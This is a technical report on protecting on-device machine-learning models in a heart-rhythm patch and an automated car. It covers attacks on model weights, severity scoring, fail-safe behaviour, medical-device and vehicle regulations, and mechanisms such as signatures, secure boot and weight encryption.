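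Those who put secrecy first can reply that the worst attacks rely on knowledge of the model's weights, so keeping the weights secret makes those attacks harder or less effective. The experiments described earlier support this. A few bit flips chosen with knowledge of the weights did more damage than millions of uncontrolled ones, and images altered using a person detector's own weights lowered its accuracy far more than images altered using an imitation of the detector.

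But many attacks don't require the weights. An attacker can replace the whole model, raise the threshold, jam the radio or drain the battery, and some methods find adversarial examples through queries alone. Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop a supplier from planting a backdoor, because the supplier already has the model. It also gives little protection if the model is public, or if an attacker can extract it from one device and use it to attack all the others.

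Secrecy is therefore most useful when an attack depends on the exact weights, the weights are hard to extract, and the attacker can't query the device freely. Secrecy matters more for the car than for the patch, because one misleading road sign could affect a whole fleet.

Keeping cryptographic keys secret is part of protecting integrity and deserves the same priority. An attacker who learns the key that signs updates can install any model, and the device will accept it as genuine. The FDA warns that leaked credentials could allow harm to many patients at once, and recommends designs in which breaking into one device does not reveal the keys of others. Manufacturers can also keep the weights secret where practical, but the device should remain safe even if an attacker knows the whole model.

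### What a severity score leaves out

The severity scores from Huckelberry and colleagues don't reflect this order of priorities. The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general standard for rating software flaws. All four attacks in this table count as difficult to carry out.

| Attack | Access | Properties harmed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through a side channel | Physical | Confidentiality | 4.2 |
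| Adversarial example | Physical | Integrity | 4.2 |
| Fault injection | Physical | Integrity and availability | 5.7 |
| Malicious model update | Nearby network | All three | 7.5 |

In version 3 of CVSS, the score for these attacks is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. One part depends on how easy the attack is and comes to about 0.52 for a difficult physical attack. The other is

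impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

where C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the attack does serious damage to that property and 0 if it does none. For theft, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60, and adding 0.52 gives 4.12, which rounds up to 4.2. An adversarial example gets the same result because integrity has the same weight as confidentiality. Fault injection harms two properties, so its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44²) ≈ 5.18 and its score 5.7.

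The formula has no term for physical injury. Stealing a heart-rhythm model and hiding an arrhythmia can both score 4.2, and a wrong answer counts the same in a toy as in a medical device. The formula also leaves out how many people an attack affects, whether anyone would notice the failure and how much time there would be to react. The malicious update gets the highest score, but its potential to reach a whole product line does not raise that score.

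Version 4 of CVSS addresses part of the problem. SecurityWeek reports that it adds safety ratings to the supplemental and environmental metrics. Supplemental metrics do not affect the final score, according to the scoring system's page, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*. Environmental metrics do, but someone has to fill them in for the particular device and its use. A manufacturer can use the score to compare how accessible different flaws are, but has to judge the possible injury separately.

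### Where research on defences is concentrated

Published defences mostly protect secrecy. A May 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues gives its scope as 71 works, which appear to be 17 papers on attacks, 44 on defences and 10 earlier surveys. In its detailed count, 27 of the 44 defences (61%) address theft of intellectual property, although the abstract puts the share at half. Another ten protect private data. Only three address integrity, and none addresses availability.

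The review found no defences against adversarial attacks either, although 6 of the 17 attack papers are about such attacks. This doesn't mean that none exist. In their own survey, Huckelberry and colleagues consider special training methods the most realistic protection against adversarial examples on small devices.

The way Tsiatsikas and colleagues chose papers may explain part of the gap. They searched for papers that used one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", so they could have missed defences described only as being for embedded systems. They also included only papers about the inference phase, which may have excluded defences applied during training. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is unclear from the review. The review found only two defence papers on tinyML, both from 2025 and both about integrity.

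### Refusing to run or continuing to serve

Integrity and availability can conflict. If the patch refuses to run a model that fails its integrity check, the patient loses monitoring. If it runs the model anyway, the check provides no protection. Refusal also lets an attacker disable the device by changing a single bit. FDA recommends weighing benefits and risks before letting a security event affect a device's normal function. The right response depends on when the check fails.

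If a new patch fails its power-on check before anyone wears it, it should not start, and the clinic can replace it. A parked car that fails the check should not drive itself, though a person may still be able to drive it. But a patch may also restart during use, for example after a brief loss of power. If it then fails the check and does not run its model, it has to alert the patient and the clinic that monitoring has stopped, because the patient would otherwise take the lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong.

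**During a heart-rhythm alarm.** Suppose the check fails just as the patch is about to report a dangerous rhythm. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. Sending it does less expected harm than suppressing it if

p × harm of a missed arrhythmia > (1 − p) × harm of a false alarm

If a missed arrhythmia is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the patch should send the alarm whenever p is above about 1%. It should mark the alarm as unverified and attach the raw heart signal so a clinician can judge it. When an unverified model raises no alarm, the patch must not report the heart as normal, because there is no similar reason to trust that result.

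The patch also shouldn't keep sending alarms from an unverified model. If someone has altered the model to flag healthy beats, the messages could drain the battery or use up a message limit like the Zio AT's. After one marked alarm, the patch should switch to a detection method that doesn't use the model.

A car shouldn't keep relying on a perception model that someone may have altered, but switching the model off at a motorway speed of 30 metres a second would leave the driving software without its main source of information. The car therefore has to use a separate fallback while it slows down and finds a safe place to stop. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop, and reaching a suitable place could take much longer. The fallback also has to be running already, because if it took two seconds to start, the car would travel 60 metres without reliable perception.

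Restoring an earlier copy of the model may help in all three cases, but the old version may contain the flaw that led to the update. FDA advises against returning to older versions unless absolutely necessary for safety, and suggests that a manufacturer could authorise each exception with a new signature. The car could store an approved backup, but the patch may not have enough flash for a second complete model.

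### Safe states and independent monitors

A safe state is the condition a device should enter when it can no longer be trusted to work correctly. For a parked car, that can mean not moving. A car on a motorway has no safe state it can enter immediately, because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. Switching off the patch isn't safe either, since the patient still has the heart condition. The best the patch can do is report that normal monitoring has stopped, keep recording the raw signal and apply a simple fallback rule.

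One such rule could raise an alarm if the heart rate stays above 150 beats a minute for 30 seconds, or if the patch detects no beat for several seconds. Doctors would have to choose the limits. The rule takes only a few lines of code, which engineers can test much more thoroughly than a neural network. It would detect many fast rhythms and long pauses, but miss an irregular rhythm at a normal rate. A loose electrode could also look like a stopped heart, so the patch needs a separate test of skin contact.

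Detecting the rhythm would still not have been enough for the Zio AT patient, because the failure was in sending the report. The patch should therefore send the clinic's server a short message at regular intervals, and the server should raise its own alert if one doesn't arrive. The patch should sign and number these messages so that an attacker can't replay old ones. The clinic then learns that monitoring has stopped, even if someone jams the radio, drains the battery or removes the patch.

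Small devices often use a watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip unless the main program regularly resets it. A watchdog detects a program that has stopped, but not one that keeps giving wrong answers. Electromagnetic pulses caused both kinds of failure in the Neural Compute Stick. To catch wrong answers, a device can run a few stored test inputs through the model and compare the results with the expected ones. This check would probably have revealed the stick's drop to below 5% accuracy, but it would probably miss an attack like that of Bai and colleagues, which made a network misclassify one chosen image and left its other answers almost unchanged.

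In the vehicle, a monitor could compare the model's list of objects with a direct radar measurement. If the radar detects something large ahead that the model doesn't report, the monitor can apply the brakes, whether the model's error came from a flipped bit, a backdoor or a sticker on a road sign. However, radar may not reliably detect a pedestrian or distinguish a bridge from an obstacle, and a monitor that is too sensitive can cause a collision by braking for no reason.

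Such a monitor is only useful if the attack on the model doesn't also disable the monitor. Two neural networks that use the same camera receive the same false image. If they come from the same supplier, they may contain the same backdoor, and if one key signs both, whoever steals it can replace both. Ideally, the monitor has its own sensor, processor, power supply and signing key, and the main computer can't change its code.

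The car has room for this, but the patch probably has only one processor and one pair of electrodes. The patch's fallback rule can run in a protected part of the chip, separate from the model, but both depend on the same heart signal and battery. If someone feeds a fake normal heartbeat into the electrodes, both will report a healthy heart.

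## What medical-device and vehicle rules require

Manufacturers of medical devices and vehicles must comply with laws and UN regulations. Regulators' guidance and industry standards are not binding, but a manufacturer that follows them can use its records as evidence that it complies with the law. Most of these texts cover "software" without mentioning machine learning models, so manufacturers have to work out whether a model's weights count as software and whether rules written for ordinary programs are enough to protect them.

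### Medical devices in the United States

Since March 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to anyone who asks for US authorisation of a "cyber device". This is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA counts any Bluetooth link or USB socket as an ability to connect, so the heart-rhythm patch qualifies even if it only ever connects to a phone. The applicant has to provide:

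1. a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
2. processes that give reasonable assurance of security, with regular updates for known problems and updates as soon as possible for critical ones
3. a list of software components, called a software bill of materials

The law doesn't mention models or weights, but FDA bases its reading of "software" partly on a definition from the US standards institute NIST that includes data stored in hardware. Weights in flash fit that definition. The list of components has to include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, but the law doesn't specify whether it should also include a network the manufacturer trained itself.

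FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, issued in February 2026, is not binding but describes what an application should contain. Its security objectives also apply to devices containing AI, and its advice covers software in general. A device should authenticate its software, version number and configuration before running them, and protect any setting that matters to safety. The patch's alarm threshold would be such a setting. FDA also asks for a "multi-patient harm view", a description of how the whole system withstands an attack on many devices at once, such as a corrupted update.

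Most model updates would get a lighter security review under this guidance. FDA distinguishes changes that may affect cybersecurity, such as a new connection or update mechanism, from changes that are unlikely to. Its examples of the second group include a changed algorithm in a device whose architecture, software structure and connections stay the same. Retraining the patch's network changes only the weights, so it seems to belong in the second group. The manufacturer can then refer to its earlier security plan, report any critical vulnerabilities and supply the list of components. That is reasonable for a legitimate improvement, but new weights can also contain a backdoor, which these documents would not reveal.

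A separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with models and covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. Mitra and colleagues list the threats it includes: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift caused by an adversary. Evasion means fooling a model with altered inputs, and inversion means working back from a model to private data. The list has no separate entry for changing the stored weights on a device already in use.

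The document still appears to be a draft in December 2026. FDA put the final version in the lower-priority half of its fiscal 2026 plan. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, told an industry conference that the centre intends to finish it. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the priorities for fiscal 2027.

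### Medical devices in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation applies to every manufacturer that sells a medical device in the EU. Its first annex requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop the devices from working as intended. The Regulation mentions software and electronic systems but not models. For a device such as the patch, which raises alarms about a patient's heart, a notified body has to check compliance. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess products.

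The main EU guidance on meeting these security requirements is MDCG 2019-16, a non-binding document written by a group of national regulators. It recommends security risk management, secure design, testing, and monitoring after sale. It treats the device as ordinary software.

The international standard IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021, describes in more detail how a manufacturer of health software should specify security requirements, model threats, test the product, deliver updates and handle reports of flaws. The standard is voluntary, and FDA names it as one possible framework for meeting its own recommendations, so a manufacturer can use much of the same evidence in both markets. Because the standard governs how manufacturers develop software, a manufacturer could follow it fully without considering whether someone could change the model's weights, unless its own threat model includes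 them.

### Vehicles

UN Regulations 155 and 156 apply in countries that approve each vehicle type before sale, including EU members and Japan. In the EU, every new car has had to meet them since July 2024. The US does not apply UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety agency's cybersecurity advice is voluntary.

Regulation 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system. An authority inspects the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from suppliers, put protections in place and test them. After sale, it must monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats to consider. None is specific to machine learning, but several apply to a perception model: piracy of proprietary software,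 falsified configuration parameters, and software that someone, such as a supplier adding a backdoor, altered before it went through a correctly working update process.

Regulation 156 covers software updates, including updates to a model. It defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, so a model's weights count as data. An update can also be a change to configuration parameters, which would include a detection threshold. The manufacturer has to identify every software version in an approved system and keep data, such as a hash, for checking its integrity. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file does.

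Manufacturers commonly use the voluntary standard ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet Regulation 155. Engineers following it describe a possible harm, trace the attacks that could cause it, and rate how feasible each attack is. They rate the harm separately for safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy. Separate ratings avoid the weakness of the general severity scores for tinyML attacks, which could give model theft and a hidden arrhythmia the same score. Theft of a perception model would rate high for financial harm and low for safety, unless the engineers also trace how an attacker could use the copy to design a misleading road sign. The standard doesn't prescribe any particular protection.

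### Malfunction, performance limit or attack

Two other standards cover vehicle hazards that don't involve an attacker. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as when radiation flips a bit in a weight and the car misses a pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a network that can't recognise a pedestrian at dusk even though its weights are intact.

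Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO 26262 calls for safety engineers to exchange information with the security team but does not cover how to analyse an attack. The cause therefore decides which standard applies, even when the effect is identical. For example, a flipped bit is a malfunction under ISO 26262 if radiation caused it, but an attack under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone flipped it with a laser. Similarly, if a network misreads a road sign because mud hides part of it, the error is a performance limit under ISO 21448, but exploiting the same weakness with a sticker designed to fool the network is an attack.

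This division makes sense because failure rates can't predict attacks, but adversarial examples can go unaddressed if each team assumes another is handling them. The security team may see them as a flaw in the network's training, and the safety team may see them as an attack outside its scope.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a voluntary, publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Of the vehicle documents, it deals most directly with models, including their training data and the evidence that a trained network is safe. Its scope includes risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but not attacks. The vehicle security documents mostly treat the model as one more piece of software.

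### The EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding rule here that explicitly covers attacks on models. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to outsiders trying to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Changing a model's weights is plainly an attempt to alter the system's outputs, so the article should cover it even though it does not mention weights separately.

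These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including the patch. AI-enabled medical devices are high-risk if a notified body has to assess them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this leaves out only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.

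Industry groups had asked legislators to regulate AI in medical devices through device law alone, as the Omnibus now does for machinery. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE complains that medical companies still face overlapping duties, and estimates that a typical small machinery firm will save up to €600,000 in the first year. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, replies that device manufacturers would have had to meet the same requirements either way and that one combined assessment covers both laws. It worries instead that notified bodies may need a new authorisation under the AI Act. The Omnibus gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for it, about six months before the duties begin.

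The overlap between the AI Act and product law may still shrink. The European Union has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can stop applying. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, to move medical devices into the group of products that sector law governs.

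Type-approved vehicles are already in that group, so Article 15 does not directly bind the manufacturer of the automated car. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until it writes rules that do so, no EU rule equivalent to Article 15 applies to the car's perception model.

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, sets security requirements for most other products with digital elements. It excludes products under the Medical Device Regulation and the EU's vehicle safety regulation, so it covers neither the patch nor the car. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the patch's manufacturer can't use this shortcut because of the exclusion. The Cyber Resilience Act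 can still help the manufacturer indirectly, because it applies to companies that sell microcontrollers with security functions as separate products.

| Text | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Applicants for US authorisation | Law | Software |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Nobody | Final | Software, firmware, settings |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Nobody | Apparently a draft | Models and training data |
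| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers selling in the EU | Law | Software |
| MDCG 2019-16 | Nobody | Final guidance | Software |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Published | Health software |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | In force | Vehicle data and code |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle manufacturers | In force | Software, including data and parameters |
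| ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Published | Vehicle systems and their software |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Published | AI models and training data |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | Law, applies to medical devices from August 2028 | Models and training data |

### One model update for the patch

Suppose the patch's manufacturer retrains the network because it misses a dangerous rhythm. The new version has the same layers but different weights and a slightly lower alarm threshold.

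In the United States, the manufacturer first assesses whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A network that flags different heartbeats almost certainly could, so the manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance before releasing it. In August 2025, FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, these plans describe future modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. If FDA has authorised a plan that covers this kind of retraining, the manufacturer can test the new network as the plan specifies and release it without another application.

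The manufacturer then signs the update. FDA recommends that the signature or an equivalent check cover both the content and the version number. It also recommends that the device validate its configuration, so the new threshold should have the same protection as the weights. The manufacturer records the test results, the risk assessment and the new version under its quality system, and updates the list of software components if any have changed.

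In the European Union, the manufacturer reassesses the clinical and security risks and, if the change is significant, asks its notified body to approve it. From August 2028, the same assessment also covers the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a patch is exempt if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully sold before then, but that a significant design change ends the exemption.

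The amended Act doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption gives the manufacturer a reason not to improve a mediocre model, because retraining the network to detect the missed rhythm would require a full assessment under the AI Act, while continuing to sell the old version would not.

### One model update for the vehicle

Suppose the car's manufacturer has a new perception model that recognises pedestrians better at dusk. Regulation 156 takes it through the following steps:

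1. **Assess.** The manufacturer identifies which vehicles can take the update and whether it affects a system that the authority has approved, such as emergency braking or automated driving. It also repeats the relevant safety and security analyses.
2. **Approve.** If the update changes approved characteristics, the authority has to extend the approval before release. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update under its certified process.
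3. **Record.** The manufacturer documents the software versions before and after the update, with the data for checking their integrity. An extended approval also requires a new software identification number, which inspectors can read from the car.
4. **Protect.** The manufacturer has to secure the update's authenticity and integrity. In practice this means a digital signature, though the Regulation leaves the method open.
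5. **Install.** The car tells its user about the update, makes sure it has enough power, and returns to the previous version or a safe state if installation fails.

The rules for the car are stricter than those for the patch in that the manufacturer must be able to show exactly which version each approved vehicle type should run. After a crash, that record would help an investigator detect that the model had been replaced. The decision in the second step still depends on the manufacturer's judgement. A perception model has millions of weights and no simple specification, so it is hard to prove that a new version leaves the approved braking behaviour unchanged.

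### What US device records show

An analysis by Mitra and colleagues gives some idea of how manufacturers have dealt with these rules in practice. It first appeared in 2025, and Springer Nature published it in 2026, according to their own page. The researchers examined public records on medical devices that use machine learning. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 such devices by the end of 2024.

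For over 65% of the devices, the public summary of the manufacturer's application described either no method of security assessment or an inadequate one. Such assessments first appeared in these summaries in 2014 and have become more common since. The 65% figure probably overstates the problem, because manufacturers may have left assessments out of these short summaries and many of the devices are older than section 524B. Still, it shows that outsiders usually can't tell how well a device is protected. The researchers often couldn't find out what kind of model a device used and had to guess from similar products.

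They also found more than 1,460 reports of adverse events involving these devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Poor image quality was the most common problem, with 421 reports, followed among the identified problems by false negative results, with 103. The researchers do not present these events as attacks, and three heart-monitoring cases show how ordinary the causes can be:

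- **BodyGuardian Heart.** The manufacturer recalled eight units because nobody had validated the pairing of the phone software with the heart monitors, so the data that reached the monitoring centre might have been inaccurate.
- **Zio AT.** In a 2019 report, a Bluetooth problem led to a missed arrhythmia that the patient had not felt.
- **LINQ II.** In a 2024 report, an AI algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as false.

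The BodyGuardian case supports requiring a device to run only an approved combination of components, since each component may have been genuine. An integrity check would not have caught the LINQ II error, because it was not caused by anyone changing the algorithm.

Most evidence of security flaws comes from devices without machine learning. Mitra and colleagues cite a recall that affected more than 90,000 insulin pump users because of a possible weakness in the remote control, and another of over 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to change their settings. Among 140 public records of medical-equipment vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2018, the most common problems included weak passwords, weak access control, and buffer overflows like the one that exposed the digit classifier on X-HEEP. Attack code was publicly available for 18 of the flaws.

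The researchers focused on false data reaching a model from connected equipment, as in their insulin example. They mentioned that an attacker could change a model's parameters through a compromised configuration file, but did not study this. Their work is good evidence that connected devices have exploitable flaws and poor public documentation, but it does not show how often anyone copies or alters a model.

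### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

None of these rules specifies how often a device must check its model or how quickly it must react to a change. FDA recommends verifying the integrity of code while it runs, but gives no interval. Regulation 156 requires a safe outcome when an update fails, but does not cover a model that becomes corrupted later, while the vehicle is on the road. The manufacturer has to derive these time limits from the possible injury, as in the examples of the patch and the car. It also has to decide how much physical attack the chip must withstand, because no rule sets a number of power traces or injected faults.

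The manufacturer also largely decides whether to keep the weights secret. FDA asks for confidentiality where disclosure could lead to patient harm, and gives cryptographic keys as an example. A manufacturer could argue that stolen weights are only a business loss, or that they help an attacker design harmful inputs and so should be protected like keys. The second argument is stronger for the car than for the patch.

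The rules also rely on the manufacturer to check what its suppliers deliver. From August 2028, the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a manufacturer that builds on a free pre-trained network may have no supplier that is required to give it this information and access. A supplier can also hide a backdoor despite an agreement, so the manufacturer has to test for one, and the LATCH experiments showed that published tests can miss such a backdoor.

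## Protecting the stored model

Under laws and guidance, a device should run only authorised software, but the manufacturer has to choose how to enforce this. Hiding a model, detecting changes to it and refusing outdated versions are separate tasks, and each needs its own mechanism. Encryption alone does not do all three, although sales material often uses "encrypted" to mean "protected".

### What each mechanism can do

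Encryption turns a model into data that looks random to anyone without the key. A checksum, such as a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), is a short number calculated from a file to detect accidental damage. A message authentication code (MAC) is a similar number, but calculating it requires a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for an altered file.

The manufacturer digitally signs the model file with a private key that never leaves its systems, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may know. A version counter stores the lowest version number that the device will accept.

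| Mechanism | Someone reads the flash | A bit flips by accident | Someone changes a weight | Someone reinstalls an old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hides the content | No help | No reliable help | No help |
| Checksum | No help | Detects it | No help | No help |
| MAC or signature | No help | Detects it | Detects it | No help |
| Version counter | No help | No help | No help | Refuses it, if the version number is signed |

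The simplest checksum is the sum of all the bytes. Suppose four 8-bit weights are 5, 12, −7 and 20, which add up to 30. An attacker changes the 5 to −123, as in the earlier bit-flip example, and so lowers the sum by 128. The attacker then raises the −7 by 128, to 121:

−123 + 12 + 121 + 20 = 30

The checksum is unchanged, but the neuron's output changes because the neuron multiplies each weight by a different input. If the scale is 0.02 and the inputs for the two altered weights are 1.5 and 0.2, the neuron's weighted sum falls by 3.33.

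A CRC catches more accidental corruption than a simple sum of the bytes because it also depends on the position of each bit. But an attacker who changes the model can keep a 32-bit CRC the same by adjusting four other bytes, even without being able to overwrite the stored CRC. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, but if the hash is stored next to the model in flash, the attacker can replace both.

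Encryption doesn't reliably prevent changes either. A stream cipher combines the data with a secret sequence of bits, the keystream, and flips each data bit where the keystream has a 1. Suppose a weight is 5 (00000101) and the keystream is 10110010. The flash then holds 10110111. An attacker can flip the top bit without knowing either number, which gives 00110111. The device decrypts this to 10000101, which is −123.

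The STM32N6 microcontroller has a general encryption engine for external memory with a mode of this kind. STMicroelectronics' *Memory cipher engine (MCE)* warns that the mode offers "no protection against bit-flip attacks". With a block cipher, changing one encrypted bit would scramble a whole block of weights, so the attacker would have less control, but without a separate check the device would still run the damaged model.

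Both a MAC and a signature detect such changes. A MAC is faster to check, but checking it requires the same secret key that creates it. If every patch holds the same MAC key, someone who extracts it from one patch can forge models for all the others. The public key that checks a signature can't be used to create one, so a signature is better for models that the manufacturer sends to many devices.

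### From the root of trust to the model file

A signature check is only as trustworthy as the code that performs it. Secure boot therefore begins with a root of trust, the small part of a device that every later check relies on to behave correctly. The STM32N6, for example, has no internal flash, as *AI Security in a Flashless World with STM32N6 and PSOC Edge* explains. Its firmware and weights are in a separate memory chip, which an attacker can remove and rewrite.

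STMicroelectronics' *System security*, a chapter of the reference manual, and STMicroelectronics' *Security with STM32N6* describe the start of the process. A complete chain would have four steps:

1. After a reset, the processor runs code from read-only memory (the boot ROM), which nobody can change. One-time fuses in the chip hold a hash of the manufacturer's public signing keys.
2. The boot ROM loads a first program from external flash, compares the attached keys with the hash in the fuses, and checks the program's signature.
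3. This program checks the main application and starts it.
4. The application checks the model before using it.

The boot ROM handles the first two steps, and the manufacturer's own software has to handle the rest. The manufacturer also has to permanently set a fuse to turn the protection on. Until then, according to STMicroelectronics, a normal start runs the first program even if its signature is incorrect.

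The last step, verifying the model's weights, is easy to leave out. In ST's development tools, the compiler writes the weights to a separate file, and a loading tool puts it at its own address in external flash. A signature on the application covers the code that reads from that address, but not the data stored there. An attacker could rewrite the weights in flash, and the device would start normally, pass every signature check and run the attacker's network.

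A patch whose model is compiled into the firmware doesn't have this gap, because one signature covers both. But a separately stored model needs less spare flash to update. If the device keeps the old version until the new one works, it needs 180 KB for a second copy of the heartbeat network, compared with 744 KB for a second copy of all the firmware in Nagarajan and Polachan's test.

The manufacturer can authenticate the stored model by putting its hash in the signed application. This ties the model to that application, but every model update then requires a newly signed application. Alternatively, the manufacturer can sign the model separately. The signed data must then include the application versions, preprocessing constants and threshold that belong with the model, or an attacker could combine genuine parts that nobody tested together.

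The device should also run the same copy of the weights that it checked. If it checks the weights in external flash and then fetches them again for every inference, an attacker with access to the memory chip can change them after the check. The STM32N6 has 4.2 MB of internal working memory, so it could copy the 180 KB heartbeat network there, then check and run that copy.

Checking the stored model takes little time. According to STMicroelectronics, the chip's fast encryption unit processes 16 bytes in 11 clock cycles. Computing a MAC over 180 KB would take about 124,000 cycles, or 0.6 milliseconds if the unit ran at 200 MHz, plus the time to read the memory.

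### Updates and old versions

For an update, the manufacturer signs everything that has to stay together:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(product ‖ version ‖ model ‖ preprocessing ‖ threshold))

The symbol ‖ means the parts are joined into one file. Including the product stops someone from loading a genuine model made for a different device, and including the version stops them from relabelling an old model as new.

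The patch first stores the package in spare flash, leaving the working model unchanged. It checks the signature, the product and the version number, then runs a few test inputs. The patch should switch to the new model and raise its version counter only once the new model works. If it raised the counter first and the new model then failed, it would reject the old model too, leaving the patient without a working model.

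If an emergency calls for an old model, the manufacturer can give it a higher version number and include that number in the new signature that FDA suggests. The device then doesn't need a special mode that accepts old versions, a mode an attacker might also find a way to use.

The counter can't be in ordinary flash, because an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old model. STMicroelectronics lists one-time fuses and battery-backed memory as places for such counters on the STM32N6. Battery-backed memory loses its contents when all power is gone. Fuses keep theirs, but each can change only once, so they allow a limited number of updates. That limit hardly matters for a patch that a patient wears for two weeks, but it could matter for a car.

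A leaked signing key defeats the counter too, because the attacker can sign a model with any version number. The STM32N6's boot ROM lets a manufacturer permanently revoke up to eight signing keys. Revocation helps only if the manufacturer notices the leak and reaches the devices before the attacker does. If the model is signed with a key that the boot ROM doesn't manage, the manufacturer needs another way to revoke it.

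In their survey, Huckelberry and colleagues also warn that RIOT-ML, a framework for remotely updating models on small devices, might give attackers more ways in, although it has some security controls. A wearable patch used for two weeks could avoid this risk by accepting no updates, provided the clinic can replace it quickly.

### Secret keys and binding a model to one chip

Unlike a public key, which only has to be protected from changes, a decryption key or MAC key also has to be kept secret. On the STM32N6, the most protected secret is a random 256-bit number, different in every chip, that ST stores in fuses during manufacture. Software can't read this number, which travels over a private connection to an encryption unit. The unit derives other keys from it, and the device manufacturer can use those to encrypt its own keys before storing them in external flash.

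This secret can also bind a model to one chip. In simplified form:

device key = Derive(chip secret, "model")
stored model = Encrypt(device key, model)

If a counterfeiter copies the patch's flash to another chip of the same type, that chip derives a different key and decrypts the model to nonsense. The manufacturer can send the same signed update to every patch and let each one encrypt its own copy.

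Device binding gives each patch its own key, so a key stolen from one patch can't decrypt files or forge codes for others. It doesn't limit the damage once a thief has decrypted the weights from one patch, because every patch runs the same model. The signature, rather than device binding, stops a chip from running the wrong model.

The factory that installs the keys could make extra devices or keep copies of the keys. STMicroelectronics describes an installation process in which each chip has its own certified key pair. This lets the manufacturer deliver keys and firmware only to genuine chips and count how many chips receive them.

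### Weight encryption in ST's Neural-ART accelerator

STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* explains how the STM32N6's neural network accelerator, the Neural-ART, can decrypt weights as it fetches them. Before installation, a developer encrypts the weights with a 128-bit key for the exact address at which the device will store them. Before an inference, trusted software loads the key into the accelerator. Units called stream engines then fetch the encrypted weights from memory and decrypt them on the way to the arithmetic circuits.

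The encryption depends on the memory address, so decryption fails if the encrypted weights are moved. This does not bind the model to one device, because a second chip with the same key could use the same file at the same address. An old file would also decrypt at its old address if the key had not changed, so the device needs a version counter too.

Decryption adds only three or four clock cycles of latency. STMicroelectronics says it uses a dedicated circuit because the chip's general memory encryption engine takes at least 11 cycles and works in 16-byte blocks, which would slow the accelerator too much. In 2024, Huckelberry and colleagues judged the overhead of memory encryption too high for most tinyML devices. ST's figures show that special hardware can keep that overhead low. On chips without such hardware, a developer might encrypt just some of the weights.

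According to ST, its tools encrypt weights and other parameters but not activations (the intermediate values passed between layers), the model's structure, or the instructions for the unit that steps the accelerator through the network. ST's *Neural-ART accelerator™ (NPU)*, another chapter of the manual, states that the hardware can encrypt activations too, so that limit comes from the tools. ST also says its article does not cover key provisioning, which means getting keys safely into each device, or isolation of the accelerator's software.

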